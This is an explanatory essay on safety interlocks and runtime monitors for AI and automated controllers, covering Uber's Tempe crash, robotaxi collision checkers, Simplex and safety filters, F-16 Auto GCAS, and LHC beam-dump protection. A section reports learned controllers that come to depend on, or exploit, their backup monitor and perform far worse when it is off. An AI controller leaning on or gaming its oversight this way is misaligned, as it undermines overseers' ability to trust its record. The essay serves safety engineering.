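The simplest way for two systems to share a brake is for the brake module to apply the stronger of their braking requests. Either system can then slow the car, and neither can release the brake while the other is applying it. Under this rule, Uber's pause at Tempe would not have affected City Safety.

This rule adds the two systems' false alarms together. Amnon Shashua, head of the self-driving technology company Mobileye, made the same point about three sensors in a 2025 talk, covered in Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*. If the car brakes whenever the camera, radar or lidar calls for it, needless braking becomes three times as likely. The alternative in Mobileye's slides is a majority vote. If each sensor is wrong 1% of the time in either direction, and the errors are independent, the results are as follows.

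| Rule | Needless braking | Missed emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor is enough | 3% | 0.0001% |
| Two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three must agree | 0.0001% | 3% |

The vote looks like a good compromise if the sensors' errors are independent. But if one error in ten had a cause that misled all three sensors, such as spray from a lorry, the majority would be wrong at least 0.1% of the time, over three times the figure in the table.

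Needless braking is dangerous mainly because of the traffic behind. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back, according to the NTSB. Drivers also run into cars that stop for good reason, so the count does not show how many followed a needless stop, but it does show that a stationary car on a busy road is a poorer safe state than a reactor with its control rods inserted. Designers can reduce the risk by making the guard account for the gap behind, but this adds another sensor that can fail and makes the braking decision more complicated.

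Taking the larger request works for brakes because more braking brings the car closer to a stop. Steering commands can't be ranked this way, and averaging them can be dangerous. If one system steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average leads straight into it. For such cases Mobileye proposes three parts: a primary system that makes a prediction, a guardian that checks whether the prediction is valid, and a fallback that the car uses if the guardian rejects it. The result is then normally wrong only if two of the three parts are wrong.

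No priority rule has any effect if the guard is off, so the controller must also have no means of disabling the guard. The brake module could accept braking requests from the controller and ignore every other message from it, including one to shut City Safety down. The drawback is that a car facing a harmless plume of steam may stay stopped until a person releases it. Each release must expire after a set time so that it doesn't become a permanent bypass.

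Designers can also prevent a system from operating while its guard is bypassed. On Uber's car, an operator engaged the driving system by pulling up a red knob and pressing a silver button. Uber could have also required a continuous signal confirming that City Safety was active, and allowed only manual driving without it. Unlike a bypass record, this safeguard doesn't depend on anyone reading it. But if the guard were out of order 2% of the time, the cars couldn't drive themselves 2% of the time, which would give staff a reason to fake the signal. And if the signal disappears at speed, the car needs to stop gently, since an abrupt stop would create the rear-end hazard again.

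Under all these rules, the controller and the guard still share the brakes as their final element, and as the brakes wear, the guard has to act at a greater distance.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. In those nine months, it and Volvo had solved both compatibility problems, so neither was fundamental. Uber had moved its own radars to a different frequency and had worked with Volvo on a rule for which system's emergency braking commands take priority in different circumstances. City Safety now stayed on while Uber's system drove.

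Uber also shortened the one-second pause in stages and then removed it, and it let the car brake hard to reduce the force of an unavoidable impact. The driving system now kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and it accounted for the possibility of pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber put a second employee back in the car and added a camera that triggered a chime if the employee in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

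When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018, the system recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The company reported no increase in false alarms without the pause. The false-alarm result is weak evidence about faster roads, because at 25 mph a car has more time to confirm a hazard before it needs to brake hard.

### Separate collision checks in 2025 and 2026

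The United States has no federal performance standards for driverless cars, so developers largely decide for themselves when their cars are safe enough (Axios, *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*, 2026). Several developers have described a separate system that checks the main one.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has a collision check that uses its own perception and algorithms to judge whether a planned path is safe, and that can intervene (Zoox, 2026). The company searches simulated traffic for the conditions most likely to cause a collision, then generates variations of them. It also replays recorded drives through new software, and tests the robotaxi on a set of rare emergencies in which it must do at least as well as a human driver. It uses closed courses to stage scenes that are hard to simulate. It also introduces faults into the vehicle's hardware and software to see whether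 the vehicle reaches a safe state.

Most of these tests measure the car as a whole. A good score could come from a planner that rarely makes mistakes or from a check that catches nearly all of them. Zoox does not report in its summary how often the check intervenes, how often it does so needlessly, or what it misses. Developers could measure a check on its own by deliberately feeding it bad plans, such as a path through a dummy pedestrian, with the driving system engaged as it would be on the road.

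Ordinary driving cannot replace such tests. Zoox has driven about three million autonomous miles, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026). At the example's rate of one emergency per 100,000 miles, the check would have been needed about 30 times. Even if it had worked every time, we could say with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about one in ten emergencies.

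Zoox's recalls suggest two kinds of failure that such a check has to withstand. In 2025, Zoox filed a recall with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, over an overconfident prediction that a car edging out of a driveway would keep going. The robotaxi planned its path around that prediction and could be left with too little time to avoid a collision. A separate check helps here only if it does not take its predictions from the main system. In 2026, The Next Web reports, Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 robotaxis because one had not recognised thick smoke and had driven into the scene of a fire in Las Vegas. Smoke could also defeat a second perception program if it relied on the same sensors.

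Waymo, which runs the larger robotaxi service, uses a learned model to generate its driving plans. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies them, and Waymo (2026) calls such an independent layer non-negotiable. But Waymo also describes this layer as AI-based, so it is a guard rather than an interlock, and the argument that a simple enough device may be free of faults does not apply to it. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2026) sets out test scenarios in which another road user creates a conflict that requires an urgent evasive manoeuvre. These tests too evaluate the complete driving system.

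Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* describes two fleets of development cars, one that drives with cameras alone and one with only radar and lidar. Testing the fleets separately shows that each subsystem can drive without the other, which a test of the combined car would not, and gives a failure rate for each. But the two fleets meet different traffic, so their results cannot show how often both subsystems would fail in the same situation. To measure that, Mobileye would have to run both subsystems on the same recorded drives and count the cases in which both were wrong.

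## Neural controllers with a simple backup: the Simplex architecture

Cutting the power makes a microwave oven safe, but an aircraft in flight needs something to keep steering it. The Simplex architecture meets this need with a second, simpler controller. According to *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026), Lui Sha and colleagues proposed the design in 1994 so that engineers could try out complex new controllers on safety-critical equipment. Engineers now also use it with neural networks.

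The AI controller normally runs the machine. A backup controller, simple enough for engineers to verify, can take over at any time, though it may do no more than stop the machine. A runtime monitor selects which controller is in charge.

The monitor only has to determine whether the backup controller could still keep the machine safe after the AI controller's next command. This is a much narrower task than judging whether the AI controller is driving well, and for a simple machine an engineer can write the check as a formula.

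### When the monitor has to hand over

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the states in which nothing has gone wrong yet from the smaller set of states from which the machine can stay safe indefinitely. Its example is a car two feet from a wall, heading toward it at 100 miles an hour. The car is still in the first set because it hasn't hit anything, but it is outside the second because no controller can prevent the crash. A monitor that waits until the car leaves the first set acts too late.

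Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the smaller set in terms of the backup controller. Let s be the machine's state, such as its position and speed, and let β(s) be the backup controller's command in that state. Let f(s, a) be the state one time step after command a. The recoverable set R is the largest set of states that meets two conditions:

1. R contains no unsafe state.
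2. If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

If the backup controller takes over while the machine is in R, the second condition keeps the machine in R at the next step, and therefore at every later step. The first condition then ensures that it never reaches an unsafe state. The switching rule is therefore that the backup controller takes over before the machine carries out any command a from the AI controller that would take it out of R, so that f(s, a) is not in R.

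This argument requires no assumptions about the AI controller. It holds for a well-trained network, a badly trained one or a random number generator, so developers can retrain the network without repeating the proof. The proof does depend on the backup controller, the function f and the measurement of s.

Phan and colleagues list three ways to apply the rule. The monitor can simulate the machine for one step and check whether it stays in R. If disturbances make the next state uncertain, the monitor can compute all the states the machine might reach. It can also shrink R by the furthest distance the machine can move in one step, and hand over control whenever the machine leaves this smaller region. This last method needs the least computation but interrupts the AI controller more often than necessary.

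For most machines, nobody can calculate R exactly. In *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, a survey from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) explain that the computation needed for the most complete method grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the machine. Designers therefore usually use a smaller set that they can prove is safe.

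The original design also had no rule for automatically returning control to the AI controller, which stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. If the monitor returns control as soon as the machine is back inside R, the AI controller may repeat its mistake at once, making the two controllers alternate rapidly. Phan and colleagues return control only when the machine is well inside R, or when a simulation shows that the AI controller would not trigger another switch for some time. The choice affects how smoothly the machine runs but not its safety, because the monitor keeps checking every command.

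### What worn brakes do to the recoverable set

Suppose a vehicle approaches an obstacle at speed v. Its brakes can slow it by a metres per second every second, and they begin to act after a delay t. The backup controller simply brakes as hard as it can. The distance it needs is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 10 m/s, with 5 m/s² of braking and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the stopping distance is 2 + 10 = 12 metres, so the monitor has to hand over when the obstacle is that far away.

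Suppose the brakes have worn and give only 3.5 m/s², but the monitor is still set for 5, so it still hands over control at 12 metres. The vehicle covers 2 metres during the delay and then brakes over the remaining 10. Its speed at the obstacle is √(10² − 2 × 3.5 × 10), or about 5.5 m/s. The vehicle would have needed 16.3 metres to stop.

If the brakes have lost a fraction q of the assumed braking and the monitor has no margin, the impact speed is v√q, where v is the original speed. Because of the square root, even a 1% loss of braking means hitting the obstacle at 10% of the original speed.

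| Actual braking | Distance needed from 10 m/s | Impact speed if the monitor acts at 12 m | Highest speed that allows a stop in 12 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 m/s² | 12.0 m | 0 | 10.0 m/s |
| 4.5 m/s² | 13.1 m | 3.2 m/s | 9.5 m/s |
| 4.0 m/s² | 14.5 m | 4.5 m/s | 9.0 m/s |
| 3.5 m/s² | 16.3 m | 5.5 m/s | 8.5 m/s |
| 2.5 m/s² | 22.0 m | 7.1 m/s | 7.3 m/s |

This is an undetected dangerous failure, although no part has broken. If the AI controller normally brakes at 2 m/s², the worn brakes may respond like new ones, and the shortfall appears only when the backup controller brakes as hard as it can. The monitor's software has no fault and the proof behind it is still valid, but the proof assumes better brakes than the vehicle now has.

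One remedy is to set the monitor for worn brakes from the start. If the owner replaces the brakes before their deceleration falls below 3.5 m/s², the monitor can always act at 16.3 metres. While the brakes are new, this is 4.3 metres earlier than necessary, so the vehicle makes more needless stops. Uber delayed its emergency braking at Tempe because it wanted to avoid needless braking.

A second remedy is to measure the brakes in service and update the monitor with the result. The test has to use maximum braking, perhaps in an empty yard before each shift, because gentle braking does not reveal the maximum deceleration. The monitor also needs a margin for wear before the next test. Suppose the maximum deceleration falls by 0.5 m/s² a year, and the monitor uses a value 0.25 m/s² below the last measurement. That margin lasts six months, so with yearly tests the monitor's value is too high for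 the second half of every year. During that time, the vehicle cannot stop in time whenever the backup controller takes over at the last moment, which makes the average PFD 0.5. With tests every six months, this contribution to the PFD falls to zero.

For random failures, halving the test interval only halves the PFD. With steady wear, there is instead a maximum test interval, equal to the margin divided by the rate of wear. Real wear is less regular, and rain can reduce braking within minutes, so a measured braking value still needs a worst-case allowance for the weather.

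The third remedy is to lower the permitted speed. At 8.5 m/s, the worn vehicle can still stop in 12 metres. Lowering the speed is the only one of the three remedies that helps if the sensor cannot detect obstacles more than 12 metres away, because the monitor then cannot act any earlier. The monitor should enforce the limit itself, since telling the AI controller to slow down would make safety depend on it again.

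Each intervention can also measure the brakes without a separate test. If the monitor records how strongly the vehicle braked as well as that it stopped, maintenance staff can see braking performance decline, just as slow trip times revealed the sticky breakers at Maine Yankee.

### Adjusting a command instead of replacing the controller

A Simplex monitor does not intervene until the last moment, and then it takes over completely. The main variant is a safety filter that changes the AI controller's command as little as possible. If a drone's AI controller commands a fast turn that would end too close to a wall, the filter may change it to a slightly wider turn. Hess and colleagues call both methods "safety filters" and compare them in a simulated braking problem.

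A vehicle starts 8 metres from an obstacle at 6 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s², with no delay. The simulated AI controller never brakes. Let the margin h be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance v²/(2a). The switching version waits until h is zero, which happens 3.6 metres from the obstacle, and then brakes as hard as it can. The adjusting version applies a limit to how fast the margin may shrink:

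dh/dt ≥ −2h

The larger the margin, the faster the rule lets it shrink. Without braking, the vehicle loses 6 metres of margin a second, so the rule takes effect when h is 3 metres, or 6.6 metres from the obstacle. From then on, the filter applies just enough braking to satisfy the inequality. At each step, it selects the permitted command closest to the AI controller's command. For many machines, this is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly. This type of rule is called a control barrier function.

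Both versions stop the vehicle in time, but the adjusting version does so more smoothly. It also tolerates worn brakes better in this example. If the brakes could give no more than 3.5 m/s², the switching version would hit the obstacle at about 3.3 m/s and the adjusting version at about 1 m/s, because the adjusting version slows the vehicle considerably before it needs more braking than the brakes can give. However, it interferes earlier, even when the AI controller was about to brake anyway.

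A third type of filter searches at every step for a way to bring the machine to a safe state. In the same example, it looks for a series of braking commands that would stop the vehicle before the obstacle within 1.5 seconds, and accepts the AI controller's command if it finds one. Its designers don't have to work out the recoverable set in advance, but the search may take too long for a complicated machine. The filter also has to keep the vehicle's speed below 7.5 m/s, because that is the most the vehicle can lose in 1.5 seconds of braking at 5 m/s².

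### Sharing a computer, sensors and brakes

If the monitor, the backup controller and the AI controller all run on one computer, Simplex protects against a bad command but not against a crash. A neural network that fills the memory or stops the operating system also stops the monitor and the backup controller. In 2009, Stanley Bak and colleagues addressed this with System-Level Simplex, which moves both to separate hardware.

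A small drone or robot may not have the budget, space, weight allowance or power for separate hardware. Nesti and colleagues, at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, instead divide one chip into two sides. They use a hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating systems and gives each its own processor cores, memory and connections. One side runs the neural network on ordinary Linux, which is a complex operating system. The other runs the monitor and the backup controller, and only it can command the motors.

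Their first test machine was a rotary inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps moving its base. They used a standard linear formula for the backup controller and estimated its recoverable set as an ellipsoid, the four-dimensional equivalent of an oval. The monitor uses the two angles and their speeds to calculate an index that is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The backup controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control when it falls below 0.1. The monitor also checks that fresh commands keep arriving, so it can respond if Linux stalls.

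When the researchers pushed the pole hard, the neural network began to lose control of it. The monitor switched to the backup controller, which steadied the pole, and the network then resumed control.

The system calculates a new command every 4 milliseconds, and in 10,000 measurements the slowest round trip to the neural network took 3.976 milliseconds. A slightly larger network would sometimes miss the deadline. That would be safe, since the monitor would detect the missing command, but the backup controller would have to take over more often.

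The monitor also departs from the switching rule by checking the present state instead of the predicted next one, so a sufficiently bad command could in principle carry the pole out of the recoverable set within one step. The researchers accepted this risk because their ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set and they never saw it happen. To check the ellipsoid, they varied the parameters of their pendulum model by 5% and found no point on the ellipsoid's boundary from which the backup controller failed. This is useful evidence about small errors in the model, but it doesn't cover changes as large as the 30% loss in the earlier example of worn brakes.

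The second machine was a small rover that drove along a corridor. Its monitor used distances from a lidar to define three zones around the rover. In the outer two, it limited the speed to 1.5 and then 1 m/s. In the innermost zone it stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. The researchers tested it in four ways:

- In a normal run, the rover reached the end of the 20-metre course without a safety stop.
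- They had the AI controller command nearly full speed, about 3 m/s, towards a wall. The zones slowed the rover and it stopped in time.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the monitor ordered a stop within 0.1 seconds.
- They doubled the network's speed commands from outside, as an attacker might. The rover wove from side to side, but the monitor limited its speed and it completed the course.

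The researchers recorded no needless stops and no missed obstacles, but a demonstration on one course does not establish a failure rate. The attack was also mild, because it only changed a number that the software was designed to accept, and nobody tried to break through the hypervisor. Three of the researchers own shares in the company that makes the hypervisor. Two sit on its board, and the third works there.

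The rover's two sides still share some components. Both use the lidar's distances, so a lidar that wrongly reported a clear corridor would mislead both the AI controller and the monitor, as a stuck level sensor would in a tank with a shared sensor. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate check for sensor faults but did not build one. Both sides also ran versions of Linux, because the lidar and motors needed its drivers, so one flaw in Linux could affect both. The researchers found the sizes of the zones by experiment on a slippery floor, so the sizes rely on an assumption about braking that will be wrong when the wheels wear or the floor changes.

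| Arrangement | The monitor can survive | The monitor still shares with the AI controller |
|---|---|---|
| One operating system | A bad command | Operating system, chip, power, sensors, motors and brakes |
| Hypervisor | Also a crash or overload of the AI controller's operating system | Hypervisor, chip, power, sensors, motors and brakes |
| Separate hardware | Also a failure of the AI controller's chip | Sensors, motors and brakes, and power unless duplicated |

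Even in the last arrangement, the computers share sensors and final elements unless the designers duplicate them. A second set of obstacle sensors is fairly easy to add to a vehicle, but a second set of brakes is harder, so measuring the condition of the brakes matters more than completely separating the computers.

The controller and monitor can also share a description of the world. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and drones that use foundation models, large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. These models would help turn camera images into an explicit list of objects and their positions, but would not control the machine directly. If the monitor relies on that list, it will also miss any pedestrian the model overlooks. The paper proposes that components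 report "unknown" when they are unsure, which helps only if the model can detect its own uncertainty.

### Backups that nobody has verified, and AI controllers that learn from them

The original Simplex design requires a backup controller that engineers have proved to be safe. For a group of aircraft that must avoid one another, such a proof may be out of reach. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the requirement by having the monitor keep a complete escape plan in store. At every time step:

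1. The AI controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller proposes a plan that begins with this command and ends in a condition that is safe indefinitely, such as a standstill or aircraft flying in separate circles.
3. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe from beginning to end, the monitor stores it in place of the old one.
4. The machine carries out the first remaining command of whichever plan is in store.

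If the new plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the machine continues with the old plan, which the monitor has already checked. A bad backup controller therefore cannot cause an accident, although it will often interrupt the AI controller. In a simulation of 15 F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, two collided when neural networks flew them without the monitor, but with it all 15 crossed and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

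Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system is always safe if the monitor is correct and starts with a safe plan. They also prove that the monitor never interferes if the AI controller's commands always leave a safe plan available and the monitor and backup controller are as good as possible. The second result matters because a monitor that rejected every new command would satisfy the first. Both proofs assume an accurate model of the machine. If the brakes have worn since engineers wrote the model, a stored plan to stop within 10 metres is no longer safe.

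Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex design keeps the verified backup controller and adds retraining for the AI controller. While the backup controller is in charge, the AI controller keeps proposing commands, but the machine does not carry them out. A simulation computes what each command would have done, and training penalises those that would have taken the machine outside the recoverable set.

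They tried this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The monitor intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 training updates. They then tested the AI controller from 1,000 random starting positions, without any protection. Before retraining, it made an unrecoverable command in 100 of these runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, the figures were 8 and 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, which made the task easier than real driving.

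A second test used a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The backup controller can only switch the insulin off, since nothing can remove a dose the pump has already delivered. The monitor therefore has to predict low blood sugar well before it occurs. It intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and, after retraining, in none of the remaining 9,600.

During operation, Neural Simplex gives the same guarantee as ordinary Simplex, under the same assumptions. But retraining treats only the commands that the monitor rejects as mistakes. The monitor may therefore intervene less often even if the AI controller makes just as many mistakes that the monitor misses, as with the retrained controller in the Therac comparison. If the monitor overestimates how well the brakes work, retraining may even teach the AI controller to drive right up to a boundary that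 is in the wrong place.

### What a filter contributes under safety standards

Hess and colleagues examine what a safety filter contributes when a company has to show under standards such as IEC 61508 that its product is safe enough. They write the rate of severe harm as a product of four factors:

rate of severe harm = R × P₁ × P₂ × P₃

R is how often the controller behaves hazardously, and P₁ is the probability that this leads to a critical event. P₂ is the probability that the system cannot control the event, and P₃ is the probability that severe harm follows. The product has to stay below a limit that the company justifies using standards and regulations.

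A filter mainly reduces P₂, the probability that a critical event is uncontrollable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI controller behaves hazardously 10 times a year, that one case in 10 becomes critical, that one critical event in five is uncontrollable (P₂ = 0.2), and that half of those cause severe harm. Severe harm then occurs 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 times a year. If a filter reduces P₂ to 0.005, the rate falls to 0.0025 a year, or once in 400 years, with no change to the AI controller.

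Hess and colleagues write that P₂ falls to zero in the ideal case. This requires complete knowledge of the possible disturbances and exact measurement of the machine and its surroundings, which no real system has. Hardware also limits how low P₂ can go. If the brakes fail to act on one demand in 200, P₂ cannot be much below 0.005, however good the filter's mathematics is. The proof covers only the logic, so the PFD calculation is also necessary to cover the parts that carry it out.

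The filter also fits a recommendation in ISO/IEC TR 5469, which advises companies to supervise an AI component while it runs and to provide a non-AI backup. Inspectors can read the filter's formula for braking distance and dispute the number in it, which they cannot do with the weights of a neural network.

According to the survey, a single proof can cover a whole class of situations, such as every approach to a stationary obstacle below a certain speed, so it might replace many individual tests, but nobody has yet measured the saving against the usual procedures. The company still has to identify the hazards and define the conditions in which the machine may operate, and proving that the safe set is correct can take as much effort as validating the controller would have. The analysis also assumes that the filter has the exact position of every obstacle, which may be nearly true on a factory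 track with fixed barriers but not on a public road, where finding the obstacles is most of the problem.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at more than 400 knots and nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft went into a dive, and an instructor in another aircraft called three times for the student to recover. At the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

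Hobbs and colleagues describe this rescue as an example of the same principle, with a human in place of the AI controller. The system, which had entered service on the F-16 in autumn 2014, plays no part in ordinary flying. It monitors for an imminent collision with the ground, and its backup manoeuvre is simple and always the same. It does not need to diagnose why the pilot has stopped responding, just as a Simplex monitor does not need to diagnose a neural network's mistake.

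An aircraft's recoverable set can shrink, as a vehicle's can. If we roughly approximate the pull-up as an arc of a circle, an aircraft in a 45-degree dive at 400 knots loses about 320 metres when it pulls up at 5 g, and about 420 metres when a heavy load or damage limits it to 4 g. A system that still assumed 5 g would then start the pull-up about 100 metres too low.

Such a system may go for years without being needed on any particular aircraft, so its owner needs a way to find hidden failures. Testing it by diving at real ground would create the hazard it is meant to prevent, as testing the Buncefield switch by overfilling the tank would have done. The owner could instead raise the ground in the system's map by several thousand feet and have the aircraft fly towards the imaginary surface. This would test the whole chain from the sensors to the control surfaces, and the height at which the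 aircraft levelled out would show how much margin remained. Unlike the lowered lever on the tank switch, a failure to restore the map would reveal itself, because the aircraft would pull up needlessly on its next low flight.

Learned programs have also flown the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research, with safety pilots on board who could take control. A safety pilot is both monitor and backup controller, and can notice problems that nobody wrote a rule for. In a short test flight, a trained pilot who expects trouble is probably a good safeguard. Over months of routine flying, the pilot's attention would probably lapse, as happened at Tempe, and an automatic system would then be more dependable at keeping the aircraft from hitting the ground.

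### Do AI controllers come to rely on the backup?

Developers often train an AI controller with the backup active, because trial and error would otherwise damage the real machine. The AI controller may then never learn to avoid danger, because the backup always does it. If the backup later fails without anyone noticing, the AI controller may behave far worse than operators would expect from its record.

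Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* by training 880 learned controllers, or agents, and evaluating them with the backup on and off. One task was to balance a pendulum. In the others, set in two or three dimensions, a spacecraft had to approach another from at least 100 metres away and arrive within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 m/s. The backup enforced a speed limit that fell as the two spacecraft got closer. The researchers trained ten agents for every combination of task, training method and backup, because the results of this kind of training depend heavily on chance.

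The table gives the share of successful attempts for one common training method and one type of Simplex backup. Some agents received a small penalty during training whenever the backup intervened.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with backup on | Success with backup off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
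| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the backup. The clearest case is docking in two dimensions without a penalty, where success fell from 92% to 34%. The penalty made dependence less likely but did not always prevent it. Identically trained agents also differed widely, so a developer cannot tell from the training method alone whether a particular agent is dependent. All the experiments simulated fairly simple tasks, and the researchers did not vary the size of the penalty.

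How training treats the backup's interventions seems to matter a great deal. Phan and colleagues trained pendulum controllers in two ways. In the first, whenever the backup replaced a dangerous command, the training process recorded the backup's command as if the agent had chosen it, so the agent never experienced the consequences of its own mistakes. In the second, it recorded the dangerous command with a heavy penalty and ended the attempt safely. When each controller was tested from 1,000 starting positions, those trained the first way issued an unrecoverable command in every test, and those trained the second way issued none.

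Training with a backup can also help. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes agents that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, which saves communication. When the researchers removed the backup and its penalty from three tasks, the agents had to send commands more often, and in two of the tasks they controlled the machine less tightly. The researchers removed both at once, so the experiment does not show which one helped. They also describe the backup as a safety floor that the learned controller can exploit in operation. A controller that does this may depend on the backup.

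Across their experiments, Hamilton and colleagues got the most consistent results by training agents without a backup and penalising them for breaking the safety limits. This is practical in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. When training must happen on a real machine, they recommend keeping the backup and penalising every intervention. They also found that backups that take over at the last moment, using a recoverable set computed in advance, were better for training than those that adjust commands continuously. An agent that gets closer to the boundary before the backup acts sees more of the situations it has to learn about.

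Developers can repeat the comparison after every update by running the new AI controller in a simulator with the backup on and then off. The two-dimensional docking agents scored 92% with the backup on but only 34% without it, and testing them only with the backup on would not have revealed the lower score. The gap shows how much the machine's safety depends on the interlock, and therefore how much harm a hidden failure in the interlock could do.

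## The Large Hadron Collider: checking the protection after every beam dump

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, sends two beams of protons in opposite directions around an underground ring and makes them collide. Each beam can carry enough energy to wreck parts of the machine. If something goes wrong, a protective system steers the beams out of the ring and into blocks of graphite. This is called a beam dump. Operators also end normal runs this way, so the system acted more than 1,000 times in 2012. After each dump, software checks the records for hidden failures, and a bad result blocks new beam from entering the ring.

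### From a wrong setting to an empty ring

At its design strength, each LHC beam stores more than 350 megajoules, according to *Experience with the LHC Beam Dump Post-Operational Checks System* by Uythoven, Axensalva and colleagues. A 400-tonne train moving at 150 km/h has about the same energy. In 2012 each beam stored no more than 146 megajoules. But Wollmann, Schmidt and colleagues write in *Machine Protection at the LHC* that losing even a small fraction of such a beam could damage the superconducting magnets, other equipment or the experiments.

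The protection worked during an incident that year. A feedback system kept the beams on course by comparing their position with a stored reference. During one run, the vertical reference suddenly changed to zero all around the ring, and the feedback system followed it, pushing the beams up to 4 millimetres off course in places. Particles began to hit a collimator, a block that trims the edge of the beam, and the resulting losses triggered a dump. The interlock responded to the lost particles, so it could work without identifying the software error.

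A dump of this kind has four steps:

1. One of more than 3,600 beam loss monitors around the ring registers too many stray particles. *Machine Protection* (2016) gives the time to a dump request as less than one turn of the beam, which is about 90 microseconds.
2. The beam interlock system passes the request on. It collects the status of about 20 subsystems, as Puccio, Castañeda Serra and colleagues, in *The CERN Beam Interlock System*, explain.
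3. The dump system waits up to one turn for the abort gap, a stretch of the beam 3 microseconds long that contains no particles. The magnets that eject the beam need this time to reach full strength.
4. Fifteen of these kicker magnets deflect the beam out of the ring within one turn. Ten more sweep it across the graphite block in a curve shaped like an "e", so that the energy does not all land in one spot.

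Including delays in the electronics, the ring is empty within about 270 microseconds of the interlock system receiving the request. Operators stepped in at Salem, but no operator could act that quickly.

The system can lose one of the 15 ejecting kickers and still dump the beam safely. *Beam Transfer and Machine Protection* (2016) lists the failures that would severely damage the machine, including losing a second kicker, ejecting the beam at the wrong angle for its energy, and never receiving the dump request. In an asynchronous dump, the kickers fire outside the abort gap and sweep part of the beam across the equipment, where special absorbers have to catch it.

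### Permission that has to keep arriving

Each subsystem continuously signals that it is ready for beam, and a combined signal, the beam permit, travels around the ring in optical fibres. *Changes to the LHC Beam Dumping System for LHC Run 2*, by Uythoven, Atanasov and colleagues, explains that the permit stops when any subsystem withdraws its permission. The loss of the permit is the request to dump the beam, so a cut fibre or a dead power supply also triggers a dump. The permit oscillates ten million times a second, so a circuit stuck on or off cannot reproduce it. The disabled switch at Buncefield carried a steady current, which gave no such protection.

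The kickers cannot work this way because they need high voltage to act. CERN therefore monitors the conditions needed for a clean dump, such as electrical power, vacuum and cooling, and if they deteriorate, it dumps the beam while a clean dump is still possible.

CERN duplicates the signal paths. In *LHC Beam Interlock System*, Todd requires two links for every interlock and a test mode that can check both. *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines* (2016) adds that critical protection should not depend on complex software or on the general computer network. The beam interlock system is therefore all hardware.

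*Operational Experience with the LHC Software Interlock System*, by Ponce, Wenninger and Wozniak, describes a second system that complements the first. The software interlock system takes seconds to react, thousands of times too slow for a sudden beam loss. But it can compare information from across the machine, and engineers can add a new test quickly. *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC* (2016) reports over 5,000 tests. After the incident with the zero reference, CERN added a test for that error.

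Operators sometimes need to run the machine without a particular input, for example during setup. CERN's *LHC Beam Interlock System* (2004) lets them mask, or temporarily ignore, certain inputs, but only while the beam is too weak to damage equipment. Fixed wiring determines which inputs can be masked, and operators can never mask the others. A signal called the Safe Beam Flag controls the masks, so they lapse when the beam becomes dangerous, even if an operator forgets to remove them. On Uber's test car at Tempe, by contrast, the bypass took effect as soon as the developmental system began to drive.

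### Tests before and during a run

For months before the first beam, CERN's engineers fired the kickers on their own. To calibrate the kickers, they pulsed each one five times at each of 18 beam energies and recorded how its current rose and fell. By the end of the first days with beam, in September 2008, the software had analysed 741,057 of these waveforms.

CERN then raises the intensity of the beam in steps. In 2012, each step required at least three successful fills (a fill lasts from the injection of a beam to its dump) totalling 20 hours of stable beams. Specialists for each system also had to complete a checklist before the larger steps. *Beam Based Measurements to Check Integrity of LHC Dump Protection Elements*, by Bracco, Bartmann and colleagues, describes other tests that use a beam to examine the absorbers that protect against an asynchronous dump.

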